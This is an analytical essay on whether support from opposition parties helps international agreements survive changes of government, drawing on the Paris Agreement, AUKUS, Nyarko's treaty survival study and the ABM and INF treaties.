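The senators also wanted a detailed account of the costs and thought it desirable for their leaders to appoint a bipartisan group to monitor the talks.

The senators voted unanimously despite wide disagreement. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem. Kerry, then a senator from Massachusetts, thought the evidence of warming was settled and wanted an agreement. He told the Senate that nothing in the resolution conflicted with the Berlin Mandate, the 1995 decision that exempted developing countries from new commitments in these talks. Byrd disagreed. He wanted binding commitments from those countries in the agreement itself and would not accept a promise to negotiate later. Kerry then corrected his statement.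 President Clinton could tell from the vote what the Senate would reject, but not whether 67 senators would accept any particular alternative.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, concludes that Clinton ignored the Senate. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

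Other governments had accepted terms that American negotiators helped write, then had to carry them out without the largest emitter. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia declined to take on targets for a second period. Milkoreit argues that the episode taught other negotiators to distrust American promises, and that this distrust was one reason they rejected Obama's proposals at the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

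### Drafting the Paris Agreement around the Senate

Obama had proposed in Copenhagen that each country choose its own target and submit to international review. His administration spent the next six years winning support for this idea, above all from China, which joined the United States in announcing targets in November 2014. The approach was not distinctively Democratic. According to a post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog, Bush's administration had wanted a similar structure but ran out of time and lacked credibility on climate change.

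The Paris Agreement's legal design let Obama join on his own authority. It bound countries to submit a target, report on it and update it, but not to meet it. The reporting duties largely repeated those in the UN climate convention of 1992, to which the Senate had consented. Obama planned to meet the American target, a cut in emissions of 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, under existing laws such as the Clean Air Act. Wirth (2016), in *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code*, notes that the United States even avoided the word "protocol" because of its associations with Kyoto.

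A dispute over one word nearly upset this arrangement on the last day of the conference, 12 December 2015. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide emission targets, where the Americans had expected "should". According to Balkinization (2015), they apparently believed that "shall" would create a legal obligation requiring approval by two-thirds of the Senate or by majorities in both houses. Kerry said the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed. The French hosts treated "shall" as a typing error and corrected it. Bodansky (2016), a specialist in climate law, also describes the word as a mistake in a provision that negotiators had meant to be non-binding.

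Wirth thinks the administration was too cautious. He argues that existing law might have supported even a binding target without a Senate vote, and that the non-binding form made the pledge easy for a new president to abandon. He is right that the pledge was easy to abandon, but a binding target would probably not have lasted much longer, since Trump left the Paris Agreement even though the agreement as a whole is binding under international law.

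Republicans heard about this plan but had little part in it. In October 2015 the State Department wrote to Corker that it was not seeking binding targets, and the chief negotiator, Todd Stern, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Republicans responded with resolutions demanding that Obama submit the agreement to the Senate. Some would also have withheld money from the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, until he did.

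Meeting the Senate's old demands did not win Republicans over. The Paris Agreement applied to China and India as well as to developed countries, so it arguably satisfied the first Byrd–Hagel condition. But in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Biniaz, for many years the State Department's lead climate lawyer, found no sign that the resolution affected how the Senate or the Trump administration judged the agreement. One possible reason is that Byrd had wanted binding commitments from developing countries, while Paris treated all countries alike by binding none of them to a target.

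The two parties could still make deals on domestic energy policy. Six days after the Paris conference ended, Obama signed a budget law that lifted a 40-year ban on exporting crude oil, as Republicans wanted, and extended tax credits for wind and solar power. A similar deal might have won a few Republican endorsements for the Paris Agreement, but almost certainly not the 21 needed for a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

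### Two exits and a return

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama formally accepts the agreement |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that he will withdraw |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden accepts the agreement again |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins |
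| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement barred any member from giving notice of withdrawal for three years after it entered into force, and withdrawal then took another year. The agreement had entered into force four days before the 2016 election, so the United States remained a member for almost all of Trump's first term. The first withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election. The country stayed in more because of the exit clause than because of any Republican's efforts. Its membership was only formal, however, since Trump abandoned the American emissions target long before he could leave.

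Because Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without Senate consent, Biden could rejoin the same way in 30 days. If consent had been required, he would have needed 17 Republican votes in an evenly divided Senate. Trump's second exit took only a year because the three-year bar on withdrawal had expired. He has since announced that the United States will also leave the 1992 convention.

### What the agreements achieved and what the exits cost

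The administration defended both agreements by arguing that the alternative was no agreement. In *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), Kerry told senators that without the deal there would be no inspectors in Iran and no universal sanctions. Neither agreement could have won the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty, which supports the decision to conclude them in another form. The Iran deal then kept Iran's nuclear programme within verified limits for more than three years. A government that expects its successor to withdraw from an agreement may still reasonably decide that a few years of it are worth having.

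The Paris Agreement has survived better. No other country followed the United States out during Trump's first term, and negotiators agreed most of the detailed rules in 2018, after he had announced the withdrawal. C2ES (2025), an American climate policy group, credits the agreement with near-universal participation and significant action, but judges that the world is still far off track. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues also call its results mixed in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (2025).

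The difference from Iran probably comes from what each partner received. Iran had agreed to limits mainly in exchange for sanctions relief, and the United States could undo even other countries' relief by threatening foreign companies. Countries in the Paris Agreement set their own targets, and many had reasons of their own to cut emissions.

The American exits still did harm. Obama had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund and paid $1 billion, and Trump refused to pay the rest. Other governments also lost a strong advocate of strict reporting rules, which China had resisted. Milkoreit expected these governments to make weaker pledges as their trust in the system declined.

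The European Union had entered the talks wanting binding targets but gave them up. Werksman, who took part in climate negotiations for several governments, describes the agreement as shaped to accommodate American domestic politics. When the United States left, the other members still had the weaker terms they had accepted to bring it in.

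## AUKUS: when a partner government asks for the opposition's support

AUKUS is a security pact under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, announced it with Joe Biden and Boris Johnson in September 2021. Morrison, who led a coalition of the Liberal and National parties, did not need opposition votes to make the deal, unlike American presidents who sought Senate approval for arms treaties. But American officials reportedly told his government that the United States would not go ahead unless the opposition Labor Party supported the pact. Morrison briefed Labor's leaders the day before the announcement. Labor backed the pact, won office eight months later and has kept to it since.

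### Why Washington cared about Australian elections

The submarines will run on nuclear reactors but carry conventional weapons. Australia wanted them because they can travel long distances with less risk of detection by Chinese forces. The United States had shared the technology only with Britain, starting in 1958, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison denies AUKUS mismanagement*. To make way for the new plan, Morrison cancelled a contract with France for diesel-powered submarines.

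gCaptain's *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026) reports that Australia has committed A$368 billion over three decades to the AUKUS submarine programme. Australia is due to receive its first American submarine in the early 2030s and to rely mainly on a new British and Australian design in the 2040s. It holds a federal election at least every three years, so the programme will have to continue through about ten elections.

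The United States also risked more than an ordinary arms seller would. It would be handing over submarines from a fleet that was already too small and sharing secrets it could not take back if a later Australian government lost interest.

### The meeting of April 2021

The request came from Andrew Shearer, the head of Australia's Office of National Intelligence. In the spring of 2021, he went to the White House and met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Indo-Pacific policy. The journalist Peter Hartcher described the meeting a year later in the Nine newspapers, and MacroBusiness' *ScoMo was right to keep AUKUS secret from Labor* (2022) reproduces his account at length.

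Campbell told Hartcher: "We asked lots of questions about politics. Would this be contentious? Would this hold?" Hartcher wrote that the Americans required a commitment from both Labor and the Liberals before going ahead, because the arrangement would be a "military marriage" lasting decades. Shearer replied that the government had not yet spoken to Labor, but that the two sides of Australian politics largely agreed on national security.

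Back in Canberra, Shearer told Morrison and his colleagues that the condition was not negotiable. Arthur Sinodinos, the Australian ambassador in Washington, reportedly warned colleagues that if the Labor leader, Anthony Albanese, said no, "the deal will be dead".

The Americans trusted Morrison to seek Labor's support and did not approach the party themselves. They had good reason, since going to Albanese directly would have revealed the Australian government's secret plans to its main rival. But they then had to rely on Morrison to decide when to ask Labor, and on his officials' opinion of what Labor would say.

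Accounts differ slightly on how long Morrison waited. Hartcher put the meeting in May and the delay at five months. Solidarity's *New details on how Australia pushed the US for nuclear subs*, a review of Andrew Fowler's book *Nuked*, dates the meeting to 30 April. That would make the delay four and a half months, the figure Albanese used.

### How well sourced the claim is

Hartcher's report appeared on 14 May 2022, a week before a federal election. Albanese immediately used it against Morrison, accusing him in SBS's *'Broke the faith and trust'* of spending four and a half months ignoring an American request in order to play "short-term politics".

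Peter Dutton, the defence minister, denied that a briefing for Labor had been a condition of the deal, arguing that the deal would not have gone ahead if it had been. But Morrison did brief Labor before the announcement, so the deal could have gone ahead even with that condition. Dutton's argument works only against the narrower claim that the Americans had set an early deadline for the briefing.

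Morrison called the report false, but he also said his government had understood "what the requirements were" and "met them 100 per cent", and noted that the pact had received bipartisan support. His remarks are more consistent with an American condition about Labor than Dutton's denial is, though Morrison did not say what the requirements were.

Campbell's account is the best evidence because he was in the room and spoke on the record. His quoted words show that the Americans asked whether Australian support would last, but not that he made Labor's agreement a condition. The evidence for that condition is Hartcher's paraphrase of what the Americans said, Hartcher's account of what Shearer told colleagues, and a second-hand remark by Sinodinos. Fowler's book covers the same meeting, but it may not be independent confirmation because the review of it quotes some of the same words and cites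 Hartcher.

The Americans probably required Labor's support in some form, since several participants seem to have described the meeting to Hartcher in similar terms. It is less certain that they asked Morrison to consult Labor months in advance. The difference matters because a partner that asks only for support can get it at the last minute, when the opposition can no longer influence the plan.

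### Secrecy as a reason not to consult

Morrison said in his defence that AUKUS was among the most confidential agreements any Australian government had made since the country's 1951 alliance with the United States and New Zealand. "I was not going to risk that on the Labor Party," he said. He suggested that Labor might have leaked the plan, and pointed to meetings between its deputy leader, Richard Marles, and Chinese diplomats.

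Secrecy was necessary because Australia still had a contract with France, and an early leak would have given the French government time to fight the cancellation and China time to campaign against the new plan. Morrison was not singling Labor out, since he also kept the plan from many of his own ministers. They included Barnaby Joyce, leader of the Nationals, Morrison's coalition partner, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *Nuked*.

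Still, secrecy is a better reason for telling few people than for telling no one in the opposition. Albanese pointed out that he already received regular national security briefings. Morrison could have told only him, perhaps in August, when most of the preparation was done. That would have added some risk of a leak, but waiting created the risk that Albanese would refuse to support the deal the day before three leaders were due to announce it.

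Leaving Labor out also gave Morrison a political advantage. With an election due within months, Albanese had to choose almost immediately between supporting the pact and looking weak on defence. We cannot know whether Morrison intended this, but the last-minute briefing made it very hard for Labor to bargain.

### One afternoon's notice

Morrison contacted Albanese on 14 September and asked him to come to Canberra. The following afternoon, officials briefed him and three colleagues, Marles, Penny Wong and Brendan O'Connor, some of whom joined remotely. Albanese called it a "good, comprehensive briefing". The announcement came at seven the next morning, Australian time.

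On the day of the announcement Albanese wrote to Morrison. The prime minister's department has since released the letter and the reply, Albanese and Morrison (2021), under freedom-of-information law. Albanese welcomed AUKUS and accepted the government's advice that nuclear-powered submarines were now the best option. He made Labor's continuing support depend on three commitments:

- Australia would not acquire nuclear weapons.
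- It would keep to its obligations on nuclear non-proliferation.
- The submarine deal would not lead to a civil nuclear industry in Australia.

Labor neither gave up nor gained much by setting these conditions. Morrison had already made all three commitments in public, and Shearer had told the White House in April that Australia wanted neither nuclear weapons nor a civil nuclear industry. But the conditions gave Labor's leaders an answer to members who feared that the submarines were a step towards a bomb, and stated grounds for withdrawing the party's support if a later government broke one of the commitments.

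Albanese also proposed a bipartisan process to ensure that Australia stayed committed "irrespective of which party is in government", noting that the next government would probably do most of the work. In its public statement, which the MP Meryl Swanson published, Labor similarly promised to propose a "joint structure".

Officials registered Albanese's letter under the title "AUKUS and Subs Bipartisan Mechanism", so they understood what he was asking for. Morrison did not mention the proposal in his reply. He thanked Albanese for Labor's support, acknowledged that non-proliferation was a condition of that support, and said he would ask officials to brief the opposition regularly.

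Regular briefings would have kept Labor informed but given it no part in decisions. Morrison had little reason to offer more, because Labor had already announced its support. An opposition that wants a role in carrying out an agreement has to ask before endorsing it, and Albanese had less than a day to do so.

Labor's support in 2021 wasn't buy-in, because the party had not influenced the pact or anything that came with it. But it was worth more than an endorsement from one American senator. Australian parties vote together far more reliably than American ones, and Labor's members of parliament backed their leaders' decision, so Albanese could speak for the whole alternative government.

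### Changes of government in three countries

| Country | Government in September 2021 | Change of governing party |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Liberal–National coalition (Morrison) | Labor (Albanese), May 2022 |
| Britain | Conservative (Johnson) | Labour (Starmer), July 2024 |
| United States | Democratic (Biden) | Republican (Trump), January 2025 |

A year after the announcement, the Lowy Institute's *AUKUS one year* described the new Labor government as having "firmly embraced" Morrison's course. Dutton, now the opposition leader, had said in June 2022 that he worried Labor was walking away from the submarine deal. He also disclosed that the defence department had been looking into buying two American Virginia-class submarines by 2030, SBS reported. His critics accused him of endangering national security, after his own government had justified excluding Labor on the grounds that it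 might leak.

The September 2021 announcement settled little about the submarines. The three governments allowed 18 months to work out the details, and Labor was in office for most of that time. In March 2023 Albanese, Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a plan they called the "optimal pathway". British and American submarines would operate from Western Australia from 2027. The United States would then sell Australia three Virginia-class submarines, two used and one new. Defense Daily gives the dates as 2032, 2035 and 2038. After that, Australia would build its own submarines in Adelaide to a design shared with Britain.

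Marles, by then defence minister, later claimed much of the credit. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Defending Australia Summit 2026 Q&A* (2026), he said that Labor had inherited a plan with no nuclear-powered submarine until the early 2040s and had negotiated the American sales to fill the gap. Dutton's disclosure suggests that the idea was not entirely Labor's, but Labor did negotiate the terms and could then defend the result as its own work. Morrison had denied Labor any influence before the announcement, and Labor gained it only by winning the election.

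Critics of AUKUS in the Labor movement tried to stop the pact at the party's national conference in August 2023, but the leadership won what Security & Defence PLUS's *Australia official statements and documents* calls an emphatic endorsement. Earlier that year, Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, had called AUKUS the "worst deal in all history".

In Britain, the pact continued with little difficulty when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. When Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June 2026, Marles said he was confident the project would continue under any successor, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Television Interview, ABC News Breakfast* (2026).

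The American change of government looked more dangerous for AUKUS. Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's defence secretary, praised the pact in February 2025, but later that year the Pentagon began a review of it under Elbridge Colby, its head of policy. Members of Congress urged Trump to keep the pact (Zhang 2025, *Lawmakers exhort Trump*). Before the review was finished, Trump told Albanese that it was "full steam ahead". The Pentagon reached the same conclusion in December, according to Defense Daily's *CRS Report Says 'Little Indication' Alternatives To AUKUS Were Examined*, though the governments kept the review secret.

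Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman from a Connecticut district where submarines are built, noted that AUKUS had survived changes of government in all three countries, according to *Secrecy over Pentagon review suggests there's stuff in there Australia doesn't want*. Colby has since called his Pentagon review the "best thing" for AUKUS, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

### Dissent within Labor in 2026

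On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced that Australia would buy only used Virginia-class submarines, so the third would no longer be new (Defense Daily, *Australia Will Only Buy Used Virginia SSNs For AUKUS*). Three days later Labor MP and former minister Ed Husic called for a "plan B" and a new vote by Labor's MPs. He accepted that the party had followed proper processes in 2021 but argued that the deal had changed (McHugh, *Ed Husic breaks rank on AUKUS, demands 'plan B' as deal changes*). Husic also had a personal grievance, because Marles had helped push him out of the cabinet.

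A group aligned with Labor had meanwhile chosen Peter Garrett, another former Labor minister, to lead an independent inquiry into AUKUS.

Marles replied that the change affected a single submarine and suited Australia because it would save money and spare the navy from running four types of submarine at once. According to Bourke's *Anthony Albanese needs a seriously minded AUKUS media tart*, the head of Australia's submarine agency told a Senate committee that Australia had lobbied for the change for 18 months. Bourke blamed the government for not explaining this to the public beforehand.

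The dispute shows that conditional support can weaken even when nobody breaks a condition. Australia has not sought nuclear weapons or started a civil nuclear industry. Husic questioned whether the submarines would arrive, an issue that Labor's three conditions did not cover.

The Nightly's *Richard Marles couldn't help but deliver an almighty slap down* reported that AUKUS critics' gains in Australian polls had alarmed parts of the Biden administration. The support of smaller parties may also matter. The Lowy Institute's *Bring out the big guns in defence of AUKUS project*, by the defence analyst Alan Dupont, warned in 2024 that a Labor government without a majority might come to depend on the Greens, who oppose the pact.

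### Why the pact has survived

Labor's endorsement in September 2021 probably made it harder for the party to change course in office, since it had told voters that the submarines were the best option. But Labor had other reasons both to endorse AUKUS and to continue with it later, and these may explain more.

Australia's two main parties saw the same threat. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS two pillars three fallacies* says the parties agree fundamentally on the strategic challenges the country faces. Shearer had used this shared view to reassure the Americans before anyone had spoken to Labor, and he judged the party correctly.

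Electoral caution also played a part. Albanese told a local party meeting that Labor governments always have to prove themselves on national security. Pearls and Irritations' *AUKUS consensus is collapsing under weight of Labor blunders* argues that this is why Labor accepted Morrison's plan in 2021 and did not reopen it after winning power. The article opposes AUKUS, but its explanation fits how quickly Labor decided. The explanation is less convincing for later years, because Labor kept the pact even after winning a much larger majority in 2025, when it could take risks on defence more safely.

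Sunk costs cannot explain the original decision, because Australia had spent little on AUKUS by May 2022. They matter more now that Australia has paid billions to expand American and British submarine production and is building a shipyard and a training academy in Adelaide. Australia also has no easy alternative, because Morrison cancelled the French contract and the navy's existing submarines, designed in the 1980s, will have to last into the 2040s. Marles argued in June 2026 that a country that changes a multi-decade project every three or four years is "by definition" not doing it.

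He supported this by pointing out that, after taking office in 2013, the Coalition planned to buy submarines first from Japan, then from France, and then through AUKUS. The same coalition that signed the French contract cancelled it, so Labor's support would not have protected France. Marles says former Coalition prime ministers are now in effect arguing for a fourth plan.

Shared views of China and electoral caution are together enough to explain why Labor kept the pact in 2022. If the American condition made a difference, it probably did so by getting Morrison to brief Labor at all, which let Albanese endorse the plan before he had to fight an election over it. A longer consultation might have produced the joint process Albanese wanted, and perhaps a firmer understanding within Labor of the delivery risks Husic later raised.

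The survival of AUKUS so far is weak evidence of American commitment to it, because the United States has received Australian money and access to a base in Western Australia and has not yet had to give up a submarine.

### What party support did not solve

The main threat to the American sales is that American shipyards build too few submarines. They would need to deliver about 2.3 a year to supply both navies, but in September 2025 they were delivering about 1.3, according to The Diplomat's *America Is Watching* (2025). The average from 2018 to 2023 was 1.2. Labs (2026), of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House committee that a navy review in early 2024 had found Virginia-class submarines running 24 to 36 months late.

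Australian support for AUKUS helps a little here, because it keeps the money coming. In June 2026 about 200 Australian tradespeople were also working in Pearl Harbor to get American submarines back to sea sooner. Britain has to rebuild the industry that will help produce the later submarines, which Stephen Lovegrove, Starmer's representative on AUKUS, called a "colossal task".

Congressional funding for AUKUS has been unreliable even though both parties support the pact. In December 2023 Congress authorised the sale of Virginia-class submarines to Australia. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, reports that a bill with $3.3 billion for the submarine industry passed the Senate in February 2024 but stalled in the House, where Republicans were fighting with Biden over border security. It adds that the government had by then been running on stopgap budgets for more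 than 150 days. Congress had not voted against AUKUS, but, as with the nuclear modernisation money promised for New START, winning support for the policy did not guarantee the annual budgets it needed.

Biden's next budget was expected to request only one submarine. The navy had bought two a year since 2011 and did buy only one in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026).

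Some legislators who favour the alliance have also said they will support the sales only if the United States builds more submarines. In July 2023, 25 Republicans wrote to Biden that selling the submarines without building more "would unacceptably weaken the U.S. fleet". Dupont points out that the 50-year treaty the three countries signed in 2024 lets the United States and Britain stop supplying submarines if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk" to their own defence. A president who supports AUKUS could therefore decline to sell Australia any submarines without breaching the treaty.

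Bipartisan agreement may even have reduced scrutiny of these problems. The Congressional Research Service found "little indication" that the governments had examined alternatives before choosing the sale of American submarines. In Australia, Labor endorsed the plan after one afternoon's briefing. With more time, it might have asked how many submarines American yards could build.

The parts of the pact that do not require selling submarines are going well. In October 2026 the Pentagon named USS Colorado as the first American submarine to join the rotating force in Western Australia (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The following month the Congressional Budget Office warned that the sales could leave the United States with fewer attack submarines through 2060. "They are wrong," said Marles, who insisted that American production was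 rising. The first sale is not due until the early 2030s, so a president elected in 2028 or later will decide whether the navy can spare a submarine.

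## Whether opposition support makes agreements last

Australia's Labor Party endorsed AUKUS in opposition and has kept it going in office, but it had its own reasons to do so, and one agreement cannot show how much the endorsement mattered. A good test would compare many agreements that the opposition supported with similar ones it did not. The closest large study instead compares US treaties, which in practice need opposition votes in the Senate, with executive agreements, which often do not.

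### Nyarko's comparison of treaties and executive agreements

The legal scholar Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. The State Department regularly publishes a list of the agreements it considers in force, and Nyarko recorded the year each agreement disappeared from it. Nyarko used the Senate's document numbers to tell treaties from executive agreements, and only about 5% were treaties.

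By 2012, about 20% of the agreements had left the list, after 7.3 years on average. The rest were still in force, so a simple average of how long agreements lasted would be misleading. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments, avoids this problem by estimating the hazard, or the chance that an agreement still in force at a given age will end in the next year. An agreement still in force in 2012 counts as a survivor for every year up to then, with no assumption about when it will end.

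Nyarko's main model is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, each x is a characteristic of the agreement, and each b measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. If b for treaties is −1.2, for example, exp(−1.2) is about 0.3, so a treaty is about 30% as likely to end in any year as an otherwise similar executive agreement.

Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. Nyarko puts the probability that a typical agreement ended within the period at about 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards (yearly hazards added together), which are always somewhat higher than the probabilities. Converting them with the formula 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, gives about 14% and 39%, which is still a wide gap. The converted figures match the survival curves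 in Nyarko's earlier draft.

Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements even when Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the White House and Congress. He also controlled for the president's strength in the Senate, measured by each party's seats and how consistently its members voted together. The State Department's list does not separate executive agreements authorised by Congress from the few that presidents make on their own authority. Nyarko therefore assumed that the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements were all of the latter kind, and treaties still lasted longer after he removed them.

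His preferred explanation comes from Lisa Martin, who argues that a president will make the effort to find 67 Senate votes only for a promise he means to keep. On this account, a treaty lasts because the president was serious about it from the start. Another possible explanation is that opposition senators who voted for a treaty make it harder for their own party to abandon it later. Treaties would outlast executive agreements under either explanation, so the main result does not show which is right.

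The draft includes a comparison, which Nyarko left out of the published article, that comes closer to measuring the effect of opposition support. He divided the agreements by how much support the president had in the Senate when making them. A treaty's hazard was about 27% of an executive agreement's when support was low and about 31% when it was high. Treaties therefore had a slightly larger advantage when presidents needed more opposition votes, but a difference of four percentage points is too small to support a strong conclusion. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and every treaty needed support from both parties.

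### Expiry, replacement and the choice of form

An agreement can drop off the State Department's list because it expired, the parties replaced it, or the other country withdrew. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that most of these endings, unlike an American withdrawal, have no bearing on American reliability. The list does not show why an agreement was removed. START I dropped off after it expired in December 2009, although the United States and Russia signed a successor four months later. The list can also make an agreement look more successful than it is, because an agreement can stay on it indefinitely even if a government is violating it or it no longer matters to anyone.

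Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, thinks Nyarko omitted the most important variable, how long the governments meant the agreement to last. Many executive agreements covered American food aid and ran for short terms so that the two sides could change the products and quantities as markets changed. The United States made four such agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. A method that treats every ending as a failure would count this series as several failures, even though the cooperation continued.

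She also argues that a fixed term can make a promise more reliable. When governments negotiated the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, established exporters such as Brazil wanted to secure their market share, while many African states were expanding production and wanted room to grow. Both groups could accept quotas that would soon expire. Governments revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. A permanent quota would probably have driven one group out or prevented an agreement.

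Koremenos tested the point on a random sample of 234 agreements worldwide, 76 of which included the United States. The American executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a planned end date, and were also more likely to deal with subjects where prices, technology or politics could change unexpectedly. This suggests that governments choose the form partly to fit the problem, and that the problem determines how long the agreement lasts.

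Nyarko answers that an expiry date may itself reflect distrust, since a government that doubts its partner may want a short agreement. Swaine concedes that this can happen but notes that nobody knows how often, or which government had the doubts. Controlling for subject matter also helps Nyarko only partly, because within the same subject a president may use treaties for the arrangements he expects to be permanent and executive agreements for the rest.

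The signalling explanation is also weak because the president does not always choose an agreement's form. Swaine recounts that the Senate, not the Soviet Union, insisted on making SALT II a treaty, and that senators did the same with the Moscow Treaty. Senators are more likely to insist when they think an agreement is important, and important agreements may last longer whatever their form.

Researchers would learn little about early consultation from even a perfect comparison of legal forms. Every treaty in the data received some opposition votes, but many of the treaties were routine. In Nyarko's draft, 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, compared with 1% of defence agreements. A senator who votes for an extradition treaty that nobody opposes has not shaped it and is unlikely to defend it ten years later. To measure the effect of buy-in, researchers would need to record when opposition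 legislators first saw each text, what they changed in it, and who ended the agreement and why.

### Changes of government in other countries

Most international agreements allow a new government to withdraw lawfully. Koremenos found withdrawal clauses in 70% of her sample. But governments seldom use them to leave international organisations. In *Hello, Goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945.

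One statistical study of withdrawals did not support the popular idea that nationalist governments drive them. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Seung-Whan Choi later disputed the finding on nationalism, arguing that it depended on how nationalism was measured. The disagreement matters to a state choosing partners because it can spot a nationalist opposition party years before that party wins an election, while a gradual divergence of interests is harder to foresee.

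Military alliances offer a more direct test of whether new leaders keep their predecessors' promises. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that nondemocratic states were more likely to break alliances after a change to a leader who relied on different social groups for support, but that such a change made little difference in democracies.

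This finding is encouraging for anyone who makes agreements with democracies, but it has two possible explanations. Democratic institutions may restrain a new leader regardless of what the opposition once thought. Or democratic governments may mostly join alliances that both main parties already accept, as Australia did with AUKUS, in which case opposition support partly explains the finding. The study measured who supported each leader, not what the opposition had thought of the alliance, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

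### Four agreements that had the opposition's votes

Several of the best-known American reversals involve agreements that passed Congress with overwhelming support from both parties.

| Agreement | Signed under | Approval | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | Senate 88–2, 1972 | George W. Bush (Republican) withdrew, 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | Senate 93–5, 1988 | Trump (Republican) withdrew, 2019 |
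| UN climate convention | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | Senate, 1992, without a recorded vote | Trump gave notice of withdrawal, 2026 |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement | Trump | House 385–41 and Senate 89–10, 2019–20 | Trump imposed tariffs, 2025, and declined to renew it, 2026 |

In all four cases, a Republican president signed the agreement and a Republican president later turned against it. The Democrats, who were the opposition when each agreement was made, did not end any of them when they held the White House. By contrast, a Democratic president concluded the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement without Republican support, and a Republican president withdrew from both. Opposition support may therefore protect an agreement from the opposition, as intended, but not from the party that signed it.

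The pattern is only suggestive, because these are well-known failures and not a random sample. It also has exceptions. A Republican Congress approved American membership of the World Health Organization in 1948 under Harry Truman, a Democrat, but Trump took the country out in January 2026.

### When a party changes its mind

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters reasoned that if either side could shield itself, the other would build more missiles to get through. Nixon's party accepted this reasoning in 1972, but Reagan wanted a large missile defence programme in the 1980s, and by the 1990s many Republicans in Congress saw the treaty as an obstacle. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill that made it national policy to deploy a limited defence of the whole country as soon as the technology allowed. Many Democrats who voted for the bill still hoped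 to negotiate changes to the treaty.

In December 2001, George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended the following June. He argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the danger now came from terrorists and smaller hostile states. By then, almost all the senators who had approved the treaty had left office. Their support had some value, since the treaty lasted thirty years and survived several changes of party in the White House, but it could not commit later Republicans who viewed missile defence differently.

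The UN climate convention lasted even longer. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and is now the first country to announce that it will leave. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a formal notification to the convention's members. The withdrawal takes effect a year after that date, so the United States is still a party.

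A treaty like this can last for decades without being a deep commitment. Koremenos argues that the United States is sometimes willing to join an agreement permanently because the text is vague and requires little change in behaviour. Her example is the convention against racial discrimination, but the climate convention also left governments free to decide how much to cut their emissions. Staying in it required little of Republicans, who could still oppose most of what later governments wanted to build on it, including the Kyoto Protocol.

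The Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention may still matter if a later president wants to rejoin. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* notes that under international law the United States could rejoin easily by notifying the UN secretary-general, but one question under domestic law is whether the 1992 consent still counts. If it does, a president could rejoin without the Senate. Otherwise, the president would need the votes of 67 senators again, and without them could not return to the Paris Agreement either, because only members of the convention can belong to it.

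### When the other state breaches

The INF Treaty, which the Senate approved with help from Democrats in 1988, ended after a dispute about Russian compliance. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty. Years of talks did not resolve the dispute, and in December 2018 the other NATO governments agreed that Russia was in breach. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

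Domestic support cannot make a foreign government comply. An opposition party endorses a bargain in which both sides give something up, and its endorsement loses much of its force once the other side stops doing so. Democrats criticised Trump's decision to withdraw from the INF Treaty, but they could not argue that the treaty was working as Reagan had promised.

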